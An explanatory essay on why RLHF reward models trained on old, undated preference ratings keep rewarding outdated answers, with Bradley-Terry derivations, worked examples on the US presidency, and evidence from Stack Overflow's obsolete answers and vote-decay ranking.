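# How reward models keep rewarding answers that have gone out of date

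## What a reward model learns from past ratings

A reward model is a language model adapted to give answers a numerical score. Developers train it on a record of which answers people preferred in the past, then use its scores to train a second language model, called the policy, which is the one the public talks to. This procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude both use it (Lambert, Gilbert and Zick, *The History and Risks of Reinforcement Learning and Human Feedback*, 2023).

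Each of those past judgements was made on a particular date, even if nobody recorded it. For example, the right answer to "Who is the president of the United States?" was Joe Biden until noon on 20 January 2025, and has been Donald Trump since then. Suppose that in 2023 a rater correctly chose Biden over Trump. (The comparison is realistic, because a chatbot trained on text from 2020 would have offered Trump's name in 2023.) A reward model trained on this choice and others like it will tend to score "Joe Biden" higher. The score doesn't change when a new president takes office, because the reward model's weights stay the same. A developer who trains a new policy against that reward model in 2026 is then rewarding a wrong answer.

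A fact has changed, in the sense used here, when one answer was correct before a known date and a different answer is correct after it. No published study seems to have tested the whole sequence of training a standard reward model, changing the facts and measuring its scores. The reasons to expect reward models to lag behind such changes are how they are trained and how long developers keep their data.

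### From a rater's choice to a score

A reward model is trained on preference pairs, each made up of a prompt, two answers and a label marking which answer a rater preferred. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* describes the usual raters as annotators whom a developer hires through a data vendor and ordinary users whose chat application asks them to choose between two replies. Some teams collect finer judgements. Anthropic's early raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, but the researchers reduced each mark to "chosen" and "rejected" before training. OpenAI's raters for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, ranked between four and nine answers to each prompt. Nine answers make 36 pairs, so a single prompt about the presidency could supply 36 training pairs, all judged on the same afternoon.

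The chosen answer in a pair is often just the better of the two on offer, as Lambert points out, and both may be wrong. Suppose that in a 2023 pair, a courteous answer naming Biden beat a curt answer naming Biden. A reward model can learn from that pair to prefer courtesy, but not whether an answer naming Biden should beat one naming Trump. So only some of the pairs that mention an old fact affect whether the model ranks an answer stating that fact above one that contradicts it.

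Developers next take a language model and attach a small layer that turns the model's internal state at the end of an answer into one number. Write r(x, y) for the score of answer y to prompt x. To connect scores with choices they use the Bradley-Terry model, a piece of statistics from 1952, which makes the probability of preferring answer A to answer B depend only on the difference between the two scores:

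P(A preferred to B, given x) = σ( r(x, A) − r(x, B) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The function σ is the logistic function, and the difference inside it is the reward margin. A margin of 0 gives a probability of 50%, and a margin of 2 gives about 88%. Adding the same constant to every score doesn't change the margins, so we can't interpret a score of 7 for "Joe Biden" without knowing what "Donald Trump" scores on the same prompt.

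Training then adjusts the model's weights to make the recorded choices as probable as possible. For each pair the loss, the quantity that training tries to shrink, is

L = −log σ( r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected) )

The loss is about 0.13 if the chosen answer already leads by 2 points and about 2.13 if it trails by 2 points, so the pair changes the weights much more in the second case. Lambert notes that developers usually make only one pass through the pairs to avoid overfitting.

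Neither formula contains a date. The inputs are a prompt and two answers, and the label says which answer won. A choice from 2022 and a choice from 2026 enter the sum in the same way and with the same weight. Time can get in only as words, when a prompt happens to mention the year. Son, Bankes and colleagues (2025), in *Right Now, Wrong Then*, identify the assumption behind this as stationarity, meaning that preferences do not change over time. When they do change, the standard methods take the disagreement between old and new labels for random noise. (Their own remedy makes the reward depend on time.)

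Once the reward model is finished, developers train the policy to earn high scores from it. In the standard objective, which Son and colleagues set out, the policy maximises its average reward minus a penalty, scaled by a number τ, for moving away from a reference model, usually the policy as it was before this stage. At the optimum, the odds of the policy giving answer A over answer B equal the reference model's odds multiplied by e^(margin/τ), where the margin is A's score minus B's. Suppose the reference model answers "Trump", the correct answer, nine times for every time it answers "Biden", but the reward model scores "Biden" one point higher. With τ at 0.5, Trump's share of those two answers falls from 90% to about 55%, and with τ at 0.25 it falls to about 14%. Real training need not reach the optimum, so these figures illustrate the direction of the effect and its sensitivity to τ more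 than any actual system, but they show that training can make a policy lose a correct answer it started with.

Some developers skip the separate reward model and train the policy directly on the preference pairs, a method called direct preference optimisation (DPO). DPO uses the same Bradley-Terry formula, with the policy's probabilities in place of the reward model's scores, so it also takes no account of dates.

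### What counts as stale reward

A reward model gives stale reward when, for a prompt x about the present, it scores the formerly correct answer higher than the currently correct one: r(x, old answer) > r(x, new answer).

This definition covers the order of two scores, not the reason for it. In the lecture *On “Preferences” and Preference Data*, Lambert lists helpfulness, honesty, tone, format and length among the qualities that a reward model combines into one number, so an outdated answer might score higher because it is longer. It might also score higher through ordinary error, since reward models and people agreed only about 60 to 75% of the time in the work that Lambert and colleagues surveyed in 2023. To attribute a particular case to old ratings, one would want to compare answers that differ only in the name, and to have some sign that the reward model ranked them correctly before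 the fact changed.

An old answer goes out of date only if the question is about the present. The answer to "Who was president in 2022?" was Joe Biden in 2023 and still is, so a reward model that scores Biden higher on that prompt is correct, however old its ratings are. A 2023 label on "Who is the president?" was also correct when it was made, and it would still be correct if the prompt included the year. Without the year, the same label can be mistaken in 2026 for a judgment about 2026.

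Raters' preferences can change even when the facts don't. People who welcomed long, bulleted replies in 2023 may have tired of them since, or an employer may have given its annotators stricter instructions. Preference drift is a change over time in which answers people prefer, whether or not any fact has changed. Lambert says that preferences drift both during and after labelling, and he calls this a problem for anyone who collects a label once and trains on it repeatedly. Preference drift overlaps with stale reward, since a changed fact will normally change what raters choose, and Son and colleagues include new information among the causes of drift. But their experiments simulate drift without changing any fact, for example by switching partway from one reward model to another that differs on safety and reasoning. Such results apply to stale reward only by analogy, because a matter of taste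 has no correct answer to check the newer preference against.

A different problem arises when further training changes how the policy writes. The raters judged an earlier model's answers, so the reward model has to score text unlike anything in its pairs. This is why developers want "on-policy" data, which here means answers from the current family of models. Fresh ratings of new answers from the current policy would fix a mismatch in style even if no facts had changed. Stale reward, however, can appear even on the same sentences that the raters saw. Lambert uses "stale" in another sense, for purchased data that a team cannot fit into its training pipeline.

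A policy may also give an outdated answer because its training text doesn't contain the new fact. If that text ends in 2024, the policy will keep naming Biden as president regardless of the reward model's scores, since reinforcement learning can only strengthen answers that the policy produces at least occasionally. To distinguish this fault from an outdated reward model, one can write both answers by hand and score them. If the answer naming Trump scores higher, the reward is correct and the fault is in the policy.

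### Where different evaluators get their facts

A trained reward model gets information about the world from its preference pairs and from stored knowledge, meaning what a model holds in its weights from training as opposed to text supplied with the prompt. The two can date from different periods. Lambert and colleagues argue that because developers build reward models from general language models, a reward model inherits the base model's whole design and training history. They list as one of the field's untested presumptions that a reward model's preferences come only from the collected pairs. A reward model could therefore score an answer naming Biden higher even if no pair was about the presidency, if its base model's training text came mostly from his term. Replacing only the pairs or only the base model would not obviously fix that.

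Many developers now use an LLM judge instead, a language model prompted to grade or compare answers. It needs no preference pairs of its own. A widely copied prompt for such judges, which Lambert reprints, lists accuracy as a criterion along with helpfulness, relevance, depth, creativity and level of detail, but includes neither today's date nor a reference answer. The judge can therefore check a changed fact only against what it learned in training. Developers can fix this quickly by switching to a newer model, without paying anyone to relabel anything. But judges' verdicts are also used as labels in preference datasets. Those labels are as fixed as a human rater's, and they rest on knowledge that is older than the labels themselves.

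Some evaluators fall between these two types. NVIDIA offers one built on the language model Qwen3-32B and fine-tuned to rate how well an answer fulfils a principle the user states. On the model's page, NVIDIA lists HelpSteer3, a set of human preferences, as the training data. Such a model can become outdated because of both its preference pairs and its base model.

In mathematics and programming, developers can often compute the reward from an answer key instead of using either kind of model. A program compares the final answer with the stored one, or runs the code against tests. The reward then depends only on the key and is as current as the key is. The product of 7 and 8 won't change, but a key that lists Biden as president will mark the right answer wrong until somebody edits it. Code tests also go out of date. The data library pandas removed `DataFrame.append` in version 2.0, released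 in 2023, so a test machine that still runs an earlier version will pass programs that crash on a current one. Both faults are easy to find because they are in the key or the test setup. Developers sometimes use correctness labels to train an "outcome reward model", which predicts whether an answer is right. This model has old answers in its weights, and correcting the key later doesn't change them.

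### How old the open data is

Researchers keep using open preference datasets for years. *TPMM-DPO* (2026) trains mainly on the "helpful" portion of Anthropic's HH-RLHF, a dataset of 169,000 pairs from 2022. *The Shape of the DPO Hyperparameter Landscape* (2026) includes training runs on 60,000 pairs from UltraFeedback, a 2023 dataset labeled by OpenAI's GPT-4 instead of people. *When Weak LLMs Speak with Confidence, Preference Alignment Gets Stronger* (2026) combines UltraFeedback with a collection of Reddit summaries from 2020. Researchers studying training methods have good reason to stick with a familiar dataset, but companies reuse open data too. NVIDIA's researchers assembled 82,000 pairs for the reward model in *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025), partly from HelpSteer2 (2024) and HelpSteer3 (2025). NVIDIA also lists HelpSteer3 in the documentation for a Nemotron 3.5 model whose preview version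 it dates to August 2026, but doesn't say there how it used the dataset.

A dataset's release date is a poor guide to the age of its labels, because people build new datasets out of old ones. *Rectifying Shortcut Behaviors in Preference-based Reward Learning* (2025) uses a mixture of close to 800,000 samples from eight sources. These include 340,025 samples from UltraFeedback, 115,396 from HH-RLHF, and 93,301 from a Reddit dataset that uses forum users' reactions instead of paid ratings. In *When Data is the Algorithm*, Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025) built a mixture called UltraMix from five existing datasets. They chose pairs by prompt quality, task type and scores from a separate reward model, but not by age. *ActiveUltraFeedback* (2026) kept only the old prompts and generated new preference data for them.

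Nobody appears to have counted how many of these pairs involve a changed fact. Djuhera and colleagues classed 51% of the prompts in the original HelpSteer as information seeking, 49% in UltraFeedback, and 37 to 38% in two other sets. These figures are an upper range at best, since the category includes explanations and summaries that will not go out of date. Djuhera and colleagues also found that an independent reward model agreed with the recorded choice in only 70 to 80% of pairs in those four sets. The remaining pairs could include outdated labels, but also careless ones and near-ties, and the figures don't distinguish between them.

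Dates would help identify outdated ratings, but the common dataset formats omit them. HH-RLHF supplies a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. NVIDIA describes HelpSteer3 as 40,476 samples, each with a domain, a language, the conversation, two responses, an overall score, and the separate verdicts and reasons of up to three annotators. That description doesn't mention a date. The publication year sets a latest possible date for the labels, but HelpSteer3 was published in 2025, the year the US presidency changed hands. A user who found a question in it about who is president could not tell from those fields whether the raters had judged the responses before or after 20 January.

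All of this concerns open data. Djuhera and colleagues observe that most frontier developers do not disclose their preference pairs, and Lambert writes that as of 2026 no open model has come with fully open human preference data and an account of how its makers collected it. He describes commercial vendors delivering labels in weekly batches over a contract of perhaps six weeks, and Meta collecting data for Llama 2 in 14 stages. Companies that buy this way probably train on fresher ratings than academics do, but outsiders cannot check whether they also retire the old batches.

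## Theory: why accumulated votes lag behind a change in the facts

When a developer adds this year's ratings to older, undated ones, the reward model is trained on all of them together. If a fact changed in between, the older and newer raters disagree, and training finds the single score margin between the old and new answers that best fits all the ratings. For a single prompt with two possible answers, we can calculate that margin exactly. It depends only on how many comparisons each answer has won in total, so the old answer scores higher until the new one has won as many comparisons.

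### The fitted margin for one pair

Take the question of who is president, with "Joe Biden" as the old answer and "Donald Trump" as the new one. Before the change, raters compared the two answers n times, and the old answer won a share p of those comparisons. After the change they made m more comparisons, and the new answer won a share q. The total wins are

W_old = pn + (1 − q)m

W_new = (1 − p)n + qm

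Write d for the reward margin, the old answer's score minus the new answer's. Adding up the Bradley-Terry loss over all n + m comparisons gives

L(d) = −W_old log σ(d) − W_new log σ(−d)

This is smallest where σ(d) = W_old / (W_old + W_new). In words, the model's predicted probability that a rater prefers the old answer equals the old answer's share of all the wins. Solving for d, with natural logarithms, gives

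d = log( W_old / W_new )

The reward is stale for as long as d is positive, which means for as long as the old answer has more total wins. Substituting the two totals, the new answer takes the lead only when

m(2q − 1) > n(2p − 1)

The term 2p − 1 is the old answer's average net wins per comparison before the change. At p = 0.9, it wins nine comparisons in ten and loses one, which averages to 0.8. So to overtake the old answer in accumulated votes, the new answer needs more net wins after the change than the old answer had built up before it.

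Suppose n is 1,000 and both p and q are 0.9. These numbers are invented, as are the others in the worked examples below.

| New comparisons (m) | Wins for old answer | Wins for new answer | Margin, old minus new | Predicted chance that a rater prefers the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 900 | 100 | 2.20 | 90% |
| 250 | 925 | 325 | 1.05 | 74% |
| 500 | 950 | 550 | 0.55 | 63% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 | 50% |
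| 2,000 | 1,100 | 1,900 | −0.55 | 37% |
| 7,000 | 1,600 | 6,400 | −1.39 | 20% |

In this example, 90% of raters choose correctly from the first day after the facts change. But the reward model scores the old answer higher until 1,000 new comparisons have arrived. Even after 7,000, it predicts that 20% of raters prefer the old answer, when the true figure is 10%.

If comparisons arrive at a steady rate and p equals q, the lag lasts as long as the developer spent collecting ratings under the old fact, so two years of old ratings take two years of new ones to cancel. A developer who stops buying ratings shortly after the change never collects enough new ones to cancel the old. The lag also depends on q. If only 60% of raters choose the new answer, perhaps because many haven't heard the news, it takes 4,000 new comparisons to cancel the old 1,000, and at 50% or below no number is enough. I expect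 q to be high for a change of president and lower for a revised drug dosage.

The same result follows from the standard method of fitting Bradley-Terry scores to a list of contests. *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities* (2025) uses that method to rank research proposals from pairwise judgements. The method repeatedly updates each proposal's strength, using its total wins and the number of times it was compared with each other proposal. With two competitors, the ratio of the fitted strengths equals the ratio of wins. The order of the contests doesn't affect the scores, so 1,000 old comparisons followed by 1,000 new ones give the same scores as those 2,000 in any other order.

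*Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) sets out the usual reading of the predicted probability, which is that it describes the choice of a rater drawn at random from a population. The 90% in the table's top row fits this reading, since nine in ten raters chose Biden. The 50% further down doesn't, because raters were never evenly split. It is an average of two populations, one that voted before the change and one that voted after.

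*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) defines hidden context as anything that affects a rater's choice but that the reward model never receives, and gives the date of the comparison as one example. It proves that Bradley-Terry training with hidden context ranks answers by Borda count, which is an answer's average probability of beating the alternatives. The proof assumes unlimited data, equally frequent comparisons of every pair and a separate, freely adjustable score for each answer.

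With two answers, Borda count and total wins give the same order. With three, the new answer can win the direct comparison and still score lower. Suppose the third answer is a refusal to say who is president, and raters make equal numbers of all three comparisons:

| Comparison | Before the change | After the change |
|---|---|---|
| Biden preferred to Trump | 90% | 10% |
| Biden preferred to the refusal | 90% | 60% |
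| Trump preferred to the refusal | 30% | 90% |

The 60% figure allows for some raters who may like a confident answer even when it's out of date. Trump leads Biden in direct comparisons once new ratings make up half the data, but his Borda count passes Biden's only when they make up 56%. With 1,000 old comparisons of each pair, that means about 1,270 new ones rather than 1,000, so the two-answer formula can understate the lag.

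### Upvotes that nobody withdraws

Some preference datasets are built from forum answers and treat the answer with more votes as the preferred one. An old answer keeps its votes after the facts change, while a new answer starts with none.

Suppose the old answer has 900 votes when the fact changes. It keeps gaining 2 votes a week from readers who don't know about the change, while the new answer starts at zero and gains 6 a week. The gap closes by 4 votes a week, so the old answer leads for 900 / 4 = 225 weeks, or more than four years. At that point both have 1,350 votes. In general, an old answer that has V votes and gains *a* votes per week stays ahead of a new one that gains *b* votes per week for V / (*b* − *a*) weeks, provided *b* is larger than *a*.

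During those four years, the new answer receives three-quarters of the votes cast each week, but a dataset builder who looks only at the totals can't see this. In week 200 the old answer still leads by 1,300 to 1,200, so the builder records a pair in which the old answer won. The label would have been the same in week 1, when the count was 902 to 6. Keeping only the winner therefore also loses the evidence that the gap has nearly closed.

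The result depends heavily on the weekly rates. If the new answer gained 3 votes a week instead of 6, the old one would lead for 900 weeks, or about 17 years. If the new answer gained 6 votes a week and readers stopped voting for the old one, the old one would still lead for 150 weeks. If earlier voters also withdrew 10 votes a week from the old answer, the new one would catch up in about 56 weeks. Real voting rates vary over time, and readers may vote more for whichever answer the site shows first.

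### Why the loss doesn't correct this by itself

A few fresh labels outweigh many old ones if the developer trains on the fresh labels alone, because wrongly ranked pairs change the weights more than correctly ranked ones.

The slope of the loss determines how hard each label pushes on the margin d. A label that agrees with the current order widens the margin with a force of 1 − σ(d), while one that contradicts it narrows the margin with a force of σ(d), which is e^d times as large. *Patterning in Practice* (Wang, Donoway and Murfet, 2026) derives the same factor for the gradient, the full set of adjustments to the model's weights: swapping the chosen and rejected answers in a pair multiplies the gradient by −e^d.

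At a margin of log 9, each agreeing label pushes the margin up with a force of 0.1, and each contradicting label pushes it down with a force of 0.9. The original 1,000 comparisons contained 900 labels for Biden and 100 for Trump. Training settled at log 9 because the combined force is 90 in each direction at that margin.

Suppose the developer trains the finished reward model further on new labels only. Nine in every ten favour Trump and one favours Biden, so the net push towards Trump starts at 9 × 0.9 − 0.1 = 8 per ten labels. If each label moves the margin by a tenth of its push, the old answer loses its lead after about 36 new labels on average. It would also take about 36 if the margin of log 9 had come from a million old comparisons, because the further training doesn't use them.

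If the developer retrains on the 1,000 old labels and 100 new ones together, the margin falls only from log 9, or 2.20, to 1.57. Once it drops below that starting value, the old labels push it back up. At 1.57, their net force in favour of Biden is about 73, which equals the new labels' net force in favour of Trump. A label that contradicts the model pushes harder than one that agrees with it, but this doesn't remove the lag, which comes from the number of old labels in the pool.

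The gradient in direct preference optimisation also gives more weight to pairs that the model currently ranks the wrong way round, whatever the age of the label (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023, *Direct Preference Optimization*).

Developers have good reason to keep the old pairs when they train on new labels. The reward model also learns from the old pairs about clarity, relevance, safety and all the facts that haven't changed, and training only on a small set of new labels could damage what it has learned.

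Keeping the pairs in date order wouldn't necessarily help either. Wang and colleagues train their reward models in one pass with a cosine schedule, a common choice that makes the weight adjustments smaller towards the end of training. If the pairs were in date order, the newest ratings would get some of the smallest adjustments.

### What reaches the policy

At the optimum, policy training multiplies the reference model's odds of the old answer to the new one by e^(d/τ), which follows from a solution by Rafailov and colleagues. Here τ (β in most papers) scales the penalty for moving away from the reference model. The penalty is a Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. Since e^d is W_old / W_new, the factor is the ratio of wins raised to the power 1/τ. A margin of log 9 therefore multiplies the odds by 9 when τ is 1, and by 9^10, about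 3.5 billion, when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, a reference model that preferred the correct answer by a million to one would turn into a policy that preferred the outdated answer by about 3,500 to one.

*On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (2024) uses τ values of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 in its experiments, so 0.1 is a plausible choice. But the value means little without the scale of the rewards, because halving every reward has the same effect as doubling τ.

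The formula also implies that the policy can recover before or after the reward model does. Suppose there are 1,000 old comparisons, as in the table, and τ is 0.1. If the reference model gives Trump nine times the probability of Biden, the optimal policy switches to Trump after about 760 new comparisons, while the reward model still scores Biden higher. If the reference model's odds are reversed, the policy switches only after about 1,320, well after the reward model has. The policy can therefore answer correctly despite a stale reward if the reference model is up to date, while an outdated reference model can make a correct reward look ineffective.

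Real training stops short of these optimal odds. Reaching them requires a policy that can represent any probability distribution over answers, and an optimiser that finds the best one. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* assumes both, and notes that developers can somewhat limit the reference model's distorting influence by stopping training early. Also, a policy that gives the outdated answer once in a million attempts will probably never produce it during training, so the high score the reward model would give it has no effect.

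The reference model may have more influence in practice than a nine-to-one example suggests. The same paper sampled two responses per prompt from Llama-2-7B, an open language model from Meta, and found that the model's relative preference between them was often close to 0 or 100%. The reward model's preferences were more evenly spread. With τ at 1, a moderate outdated margin would change little in those lopsided cases. The lopsidedness may come partly from differences in length, since longer responses usually have much lower probabilities, so it might be weaker for two short answers that differ only in a name.

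Stopping short of the optimum doesn't always make the error milder. *Binary Rewards and Reinforcement Learning* (2026) studies rewards that mark each answer simply as valid or invalid. It argues that a real model may be unable to represent the optimum, and that training with a small τ then tends towards a policy concentrated on very few valid answers. If an old answer key decides what is valid, those answers will be outdated. The paper predicts this concentration only qualitatively and gives no rate for it.

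*Rate or Fate?* (2026) models training with an error-prone checker and reaches a related conclusion. If the checker's signal is wrong on balance and there is no KL penalty, bad answers take over completely. Any positive penalty prevents a complete takeover, but if the penalty is small enough, the share of bad answers can still settle arbitrarily close to 100%. This suggests that the 3.5 billion figure indicates how strongly the objective favours the old answer, not how often a deployed chatbot would give it.

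### From one pair to a whole reward model

The derivation assumes that training can set the margin for one pair freely. An actual reward model scores every prompt with the same set of weights, and few datasets are likely to contain 1,000 comparisons of the same two sentences. In practice, n and m would have to count related pairs, which influence each other by unknown amounts.

New labels on "Who is the president?" might also correct the scores for "Who lives in the White House?", which would make the lag shorter than the count for the second question implies. If they had no effect on those scores, the reward model would be current on one wording and stale on another. Or the correction might spread too far and lower the score of "Joe Biden" as the answer to "Who was president in 2022?", where it is still correct. The base model's stored knowledge can further affect the lag by putting either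 answer ahead before training on any pairs begins.

*When Distance Distracts* (Xie, Bai and colleagues, 2025) shows that the size of an update depends on the reward model's error and also on the distance between its internal representations of the two answers. Among pairs with about the same error, gradients were larger where the representations were further apart. On RewardBench, a benchmark for reward models, pairs about reasoning, which often differ by a single decisive mistake, had the smallest distances and the weakest updates. Compensating for distance raised accuracy on that category by more than 5%.

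Two answers that differ only in the president's name may be similarly close. Since this small distance weakens old and new labels on the same pair equally, it doesn't change the break-even point of 1,000 comparisons. But it gives these labels less influence than labels on pairs whose answers differ in many ways, so a single pass through the data may end before the margin reaches the value that the counts imply.

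When the old raters were unanimous, a single training pass helps by limiting the margin. With p at 1 and no new comparisons, the formula gives an infinite margin, because each increase in the margin still lowers the loss a little. Siththaranjan and colleagues handle such cases by adding a penalty on large scores. In ordinary training, the margin stays finite because training ends.

Wang and colleagues provide some evidence that labels can change a reward model's scores on unseen prompts that resemble the training pairs in form. They reweighted 74,508 preference pairs to reduce a reward model's bias towards long and heavily formatted answers. As a side effect, its accuracy fell by 44 percentage points on a set of harmless but alarming-sounding test prompts, for which the correct response was a long, helpful answer and the wrong one a short refusal. The researchers traced much of the fall to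 2,112 training pairs with the same structure, many of which the method had in effect relabelled in favour of the refusal. When they restored the normal weight of those pairs, under 3% of the total, and trained again, the fall was only 13 points. However, the experiment involved refusals and length, and the model might treat two questions about the presidency as less alike than two refusals.

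## Evidence from forums whose votes train reward models

The lag derived above should be easiest to find in data from public forums, where old votes normally stay in the totals. These forums also show when users posted each answer, what readers later said about it and whether anyone corrected it.

### How votes become labels

Anthropic trained its early reward models on forum votes before training them on its own raters' choices. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) reports that 5.8 million of the training pairs came from StackExchange, a network of question-and-answer sites that includes the programming site Stack Overflow. Another 1.1 million came from Reddit, and 1.4 million compared Wikipedia pages before and after an editor removed suspected vandalism. After this extra stage, the models needed fewer human ratings to reach a given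 accuracy.

On StackExchange, the person who asked a question can mark one answer as accepted. The researchers combined that mark with the votes:

score = log₂(1 + upvotes), rounded to the nearest whole number, plus 1 if the asker accepted the answer

An answer with a negative vote total scored −1. For each question, the researchers drew two answers with different scores and labelled the higher-scoring one as better. They skipped questions whose answers all had the same score.

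Suppose an old, accepted answer has 900 upvotes and a newer one has 60. For the old answer, log₂ of 901 is about 9.8, which rounds to 10, and the accepted mark raises the score to 11. The newer answer scores 6, because log₂ of 61 is about 5.9. The reward model therefore learns to score the old answer higher, even if only the newer one is still correct.

On a logarithmic scale, the point for acceptance is worth about as much as doubling the votes. If the accepted old answer stays at 900 votes, the new one needs 1,448 to tie and 2,896 to win. In the earlier example, the old answer gained 2 votes a week and the new one 6, so the new one took the lead after 225 weeks. If the old answer also has the accepted mark, the new one first scores higher under Anthropic's rule in week 966, more than 18 years after the change. Voting rates wouldn't stay constant that long, but the rule can prolong a lag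 already in the votes.

Rounding sometimes stops a small lead in votes from deciding which answer counts as better. For example, answers with 1,300 and 1,200 votes both score 10 if neither has the accepted mark, so the researchers would not have used that pair. Their rule for Reddit had no such safeguard, because the comment with more upvotes always counted as better.

Recent papers still use forum votes. *WorldPM* (2025) draws two random responses to a post on StackExchange, Reddit or Quora, and labels the one with more net votes as better. *PrefPalette* (2025) takes about 6.8 million pairs from 680 Reddit communities, all from 2022. Limiting the data to one year leaves less time for a fact to change between two comments, but the labels can't reflect anything that happened later. *LLUMI* (2026) uses Reddit votes in building 4,390 pairs for direct preference optimisation. It covers supportive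 replies about mental health, and I expect fewer of those than of answers about software to depend on facts that have changed.

### How often users correct outdated answers

Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2019), in *An Empirical Study of Obsolete Answers on Stack Overflow*, searched a copy of the site published in August 2017 for answers with comments containing "deprecated", "outdated", "obsolete" or "out of date". They left out threads where the same word appeared in the question or any answer, since obsolescence might have been the topic there. This left 52,177 answers. They checked 669 of these by hand and found that 167 weren't outdated, so the selection was about 75% accurate.

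The researchers then continued sampling until they had 669 answers that were in fact outdated. Users had updated only 20.5% of them after the comment, and had added a new answer in 6.3% of cases. These reactions took 118 days on average. Across the whole collection, the researchers found no asker who had moved the accepted mark to a different answer. A rule like Anthropic's would therefore keep giving the extra point to the 44.1% of outdated answers that had the mark.

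The true rate of correction may be somewhat higher, because the keyword rule would have excluded any thread where an author responded to a comment by adding "this method is deprecated" to the answer. But Zhang and colleagues also ran a check that didn't depend on comments. Internet standards are published as numbered documents called RFCs, and an official list records when one replaces another. The researchers found 10,793 answers that mentioned a replaced RFC, of which users had updated only 611 (5.7%).

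The effect on training depends on how an outdated answer is corrected. If somebody edits the answer, it keeps its votes and its text becomes correct, so a label based on those votes can become correct too. A new answer starts with no votes. A comment doesn't change the label, even though 44.8% of the comments that Zhang and colleagues examined supplied an updated solution. Anthropic's StackExchange format contains only the question and an answer, so the reward model's input leaves out corrections that a human reader would find just below the answer.

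However, readers flagged 58.4% of these answers within 24 hours of posting, and Zhang and colleagues conclude that these were probably obsolete from the start. One used an obsolete programming interface, and a commenter pointed this out within two minutes. Old votes can't explain why such an answer ranks highly, because all its votes came after the change. In the earlier derivation, the problem is a low q, the share of raters who choose the new answer. Giving recent votes more weight wouldn't help if recent voters are also misinformed.

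The other 41.6% may be cases of lag, though some may also have been outdated when posted without anybody noticing that day. Zhang and colleagues also classed 63.8% of the outdated answers as "legacy", meaning they still worked for some users but were no longer the recommended solution. A reward model that prefers such an answer is wrong for a user with the current version of the software but may be right for a user with an old one.

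Flagged answers are a small part of the site. Even for node.js, the topic with the highest rate, they made up 0.36% of all answers. That figure leaves out any outdated answer that nobody had flagged in those words. It also doesn't measure how many outdated answers had more votes than a current one, and the label depends on that vote comparison.

### Why an early lead tends to last

The steady-rate example assumed that an answer's lead has no effect on how many votes it receives. In practice, a lead attracts more votes. *Rating Effects on Social News Posts and Comments* (2016) explains that sites place highly rated posts nearer the top, where more people see and rate them. It also reports an experiment in which Lerman and Hogg asked users to rate posts under several orderings. The outcomes differed greatly between orderings, and a random order produced the least biased ratings.

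Rand, Lerman and colleagues analysed votes in 250 StackExchange communities and concluded that users rely on simple cues instead of evaluating every answer. An answer's position on the page influenced voters, and they were more likely to vote for an answer after the asker had accepted it. Anthropic's rule therefore counts acceptance twice, once through the added point and again through the votes it attracts. In *Knowledge fixation and accretion*, Matthews (2014) found that the timing of an answer strongly predicts whether the asker accepts it.

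A small effect of this kind can make a lag much longer. Suppose that the old answer's position moves one vote a week from the new answer to the old one. The old answer then gains 3 votes a week instead of 2, the new answer gains 5 instead of 6, and the old answer leads for 450 weeks instead of 225. None of these studies examined answers before and after a fact changed, so the size of the shift in such cases is unknown.

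### Stack Overflow's attempts to rank current answers first

Stack Overflow has tried to reduce the problem for its readers. In the post that launched its Outdated Answers project, it reported that 13.8% of users in a satisfaction survey named answer quality as one of the most frustrating things about the site. In 2021, it stopped pinning the accepted answer to the top of the page and began sorting all answers by votes, a change it said users had been requesting since 2013. Accepted answers became less prominent, but they are still marked in the data, and anyone building a preference dataset can still award them a point.

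Sorting by votes still favours old answers. In a March 2022 post, Stack Overflow acknowledged that a vote from the site's first day counted as much as a new one, and that old answers had too few downvotes to offset their years of upvotes. A commenter pointed out that people can't withdraw an old vote unless somebody edits the answer. So a reader who learns that a solution no longer works often can't take back their upvote.

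The company's data did suggest that recent votes could be useful. Among answers with a positive score, about a fifth of upvotes arrived on the first day, but most arrived after the answer was two years old. In June 2022, Stack Overflow (2022) launched an optional sorting method called Trending, in which each vote loses half its value every year:

value of a vote = (1/2)^(age in days / 365)

Downvotes lose value at the same rate. In the steady-voting example, if all of the old answer's 900 votes had been cast just before the fact changed, Trending would put the new answer first after about 104 weeks instead of 225. If those votes had arrived evenly over the previous nine years, the new answer would move into first place after about 29 weeks. The method therefore helps most when the old answer earned its votes long before the change.

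Stack Overflow chose yearly halving after testing four rates on users. The other three cut a vote's value to about 18%, 3% and 0.1% after one year. The company reports that yearly halving performed best in every respect, including how users copied and voted on answers and whether they said in a survey that the best answer was at or near the top. These measures all concern whether people found the answers useful, which overlaps with whether the answers were current but isn't the same.

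Before the test, the company calculated how often each rate would change the top answer on eligible questions. Yearly halving changed it on 7.5%, or about 182,000 questions, and the others changed it on 11.4 to 13.2%. These figures are the best available indication of how often total votes and recent votes put different answers first. They don't estimate how many top answers are out of date. The calculation left out votes more than five years old, and a few recent votes could change the order. The company had also rejected earlier versions because they changed only 5% of top answers and it wanted a larger effect.

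Users raised several objections:

- Recent votes don't show that an answer is current. People also upvote new answers that repeat old ones. *Towards Recency Ranking in Community Question Answering* (2017) makes a related distinction, defining a fresh answer by whether its content is up to date and not by when somebody posted it.
- On questions with few votes, one or two recent ones can decide the order. A user suggested slower decay for such questions and faster decay for popular ones.
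- Upvotes and downvotes get equal weight, although users cast downvotes less often and, some argued, with more thought. One commenter also asked why a downvote should fade, since a bad solution doesn't improve with age.
- A reader who returns to an old answer and finds that it still works can't renew the earlier vote, so correct old answers lose value along with outdated ones.

The first two seem the most serious for anyone who wants to use the same method on training labels. Trending also can't remove the effect of position, because recent visitors first saw the answer that had been at the top for years.

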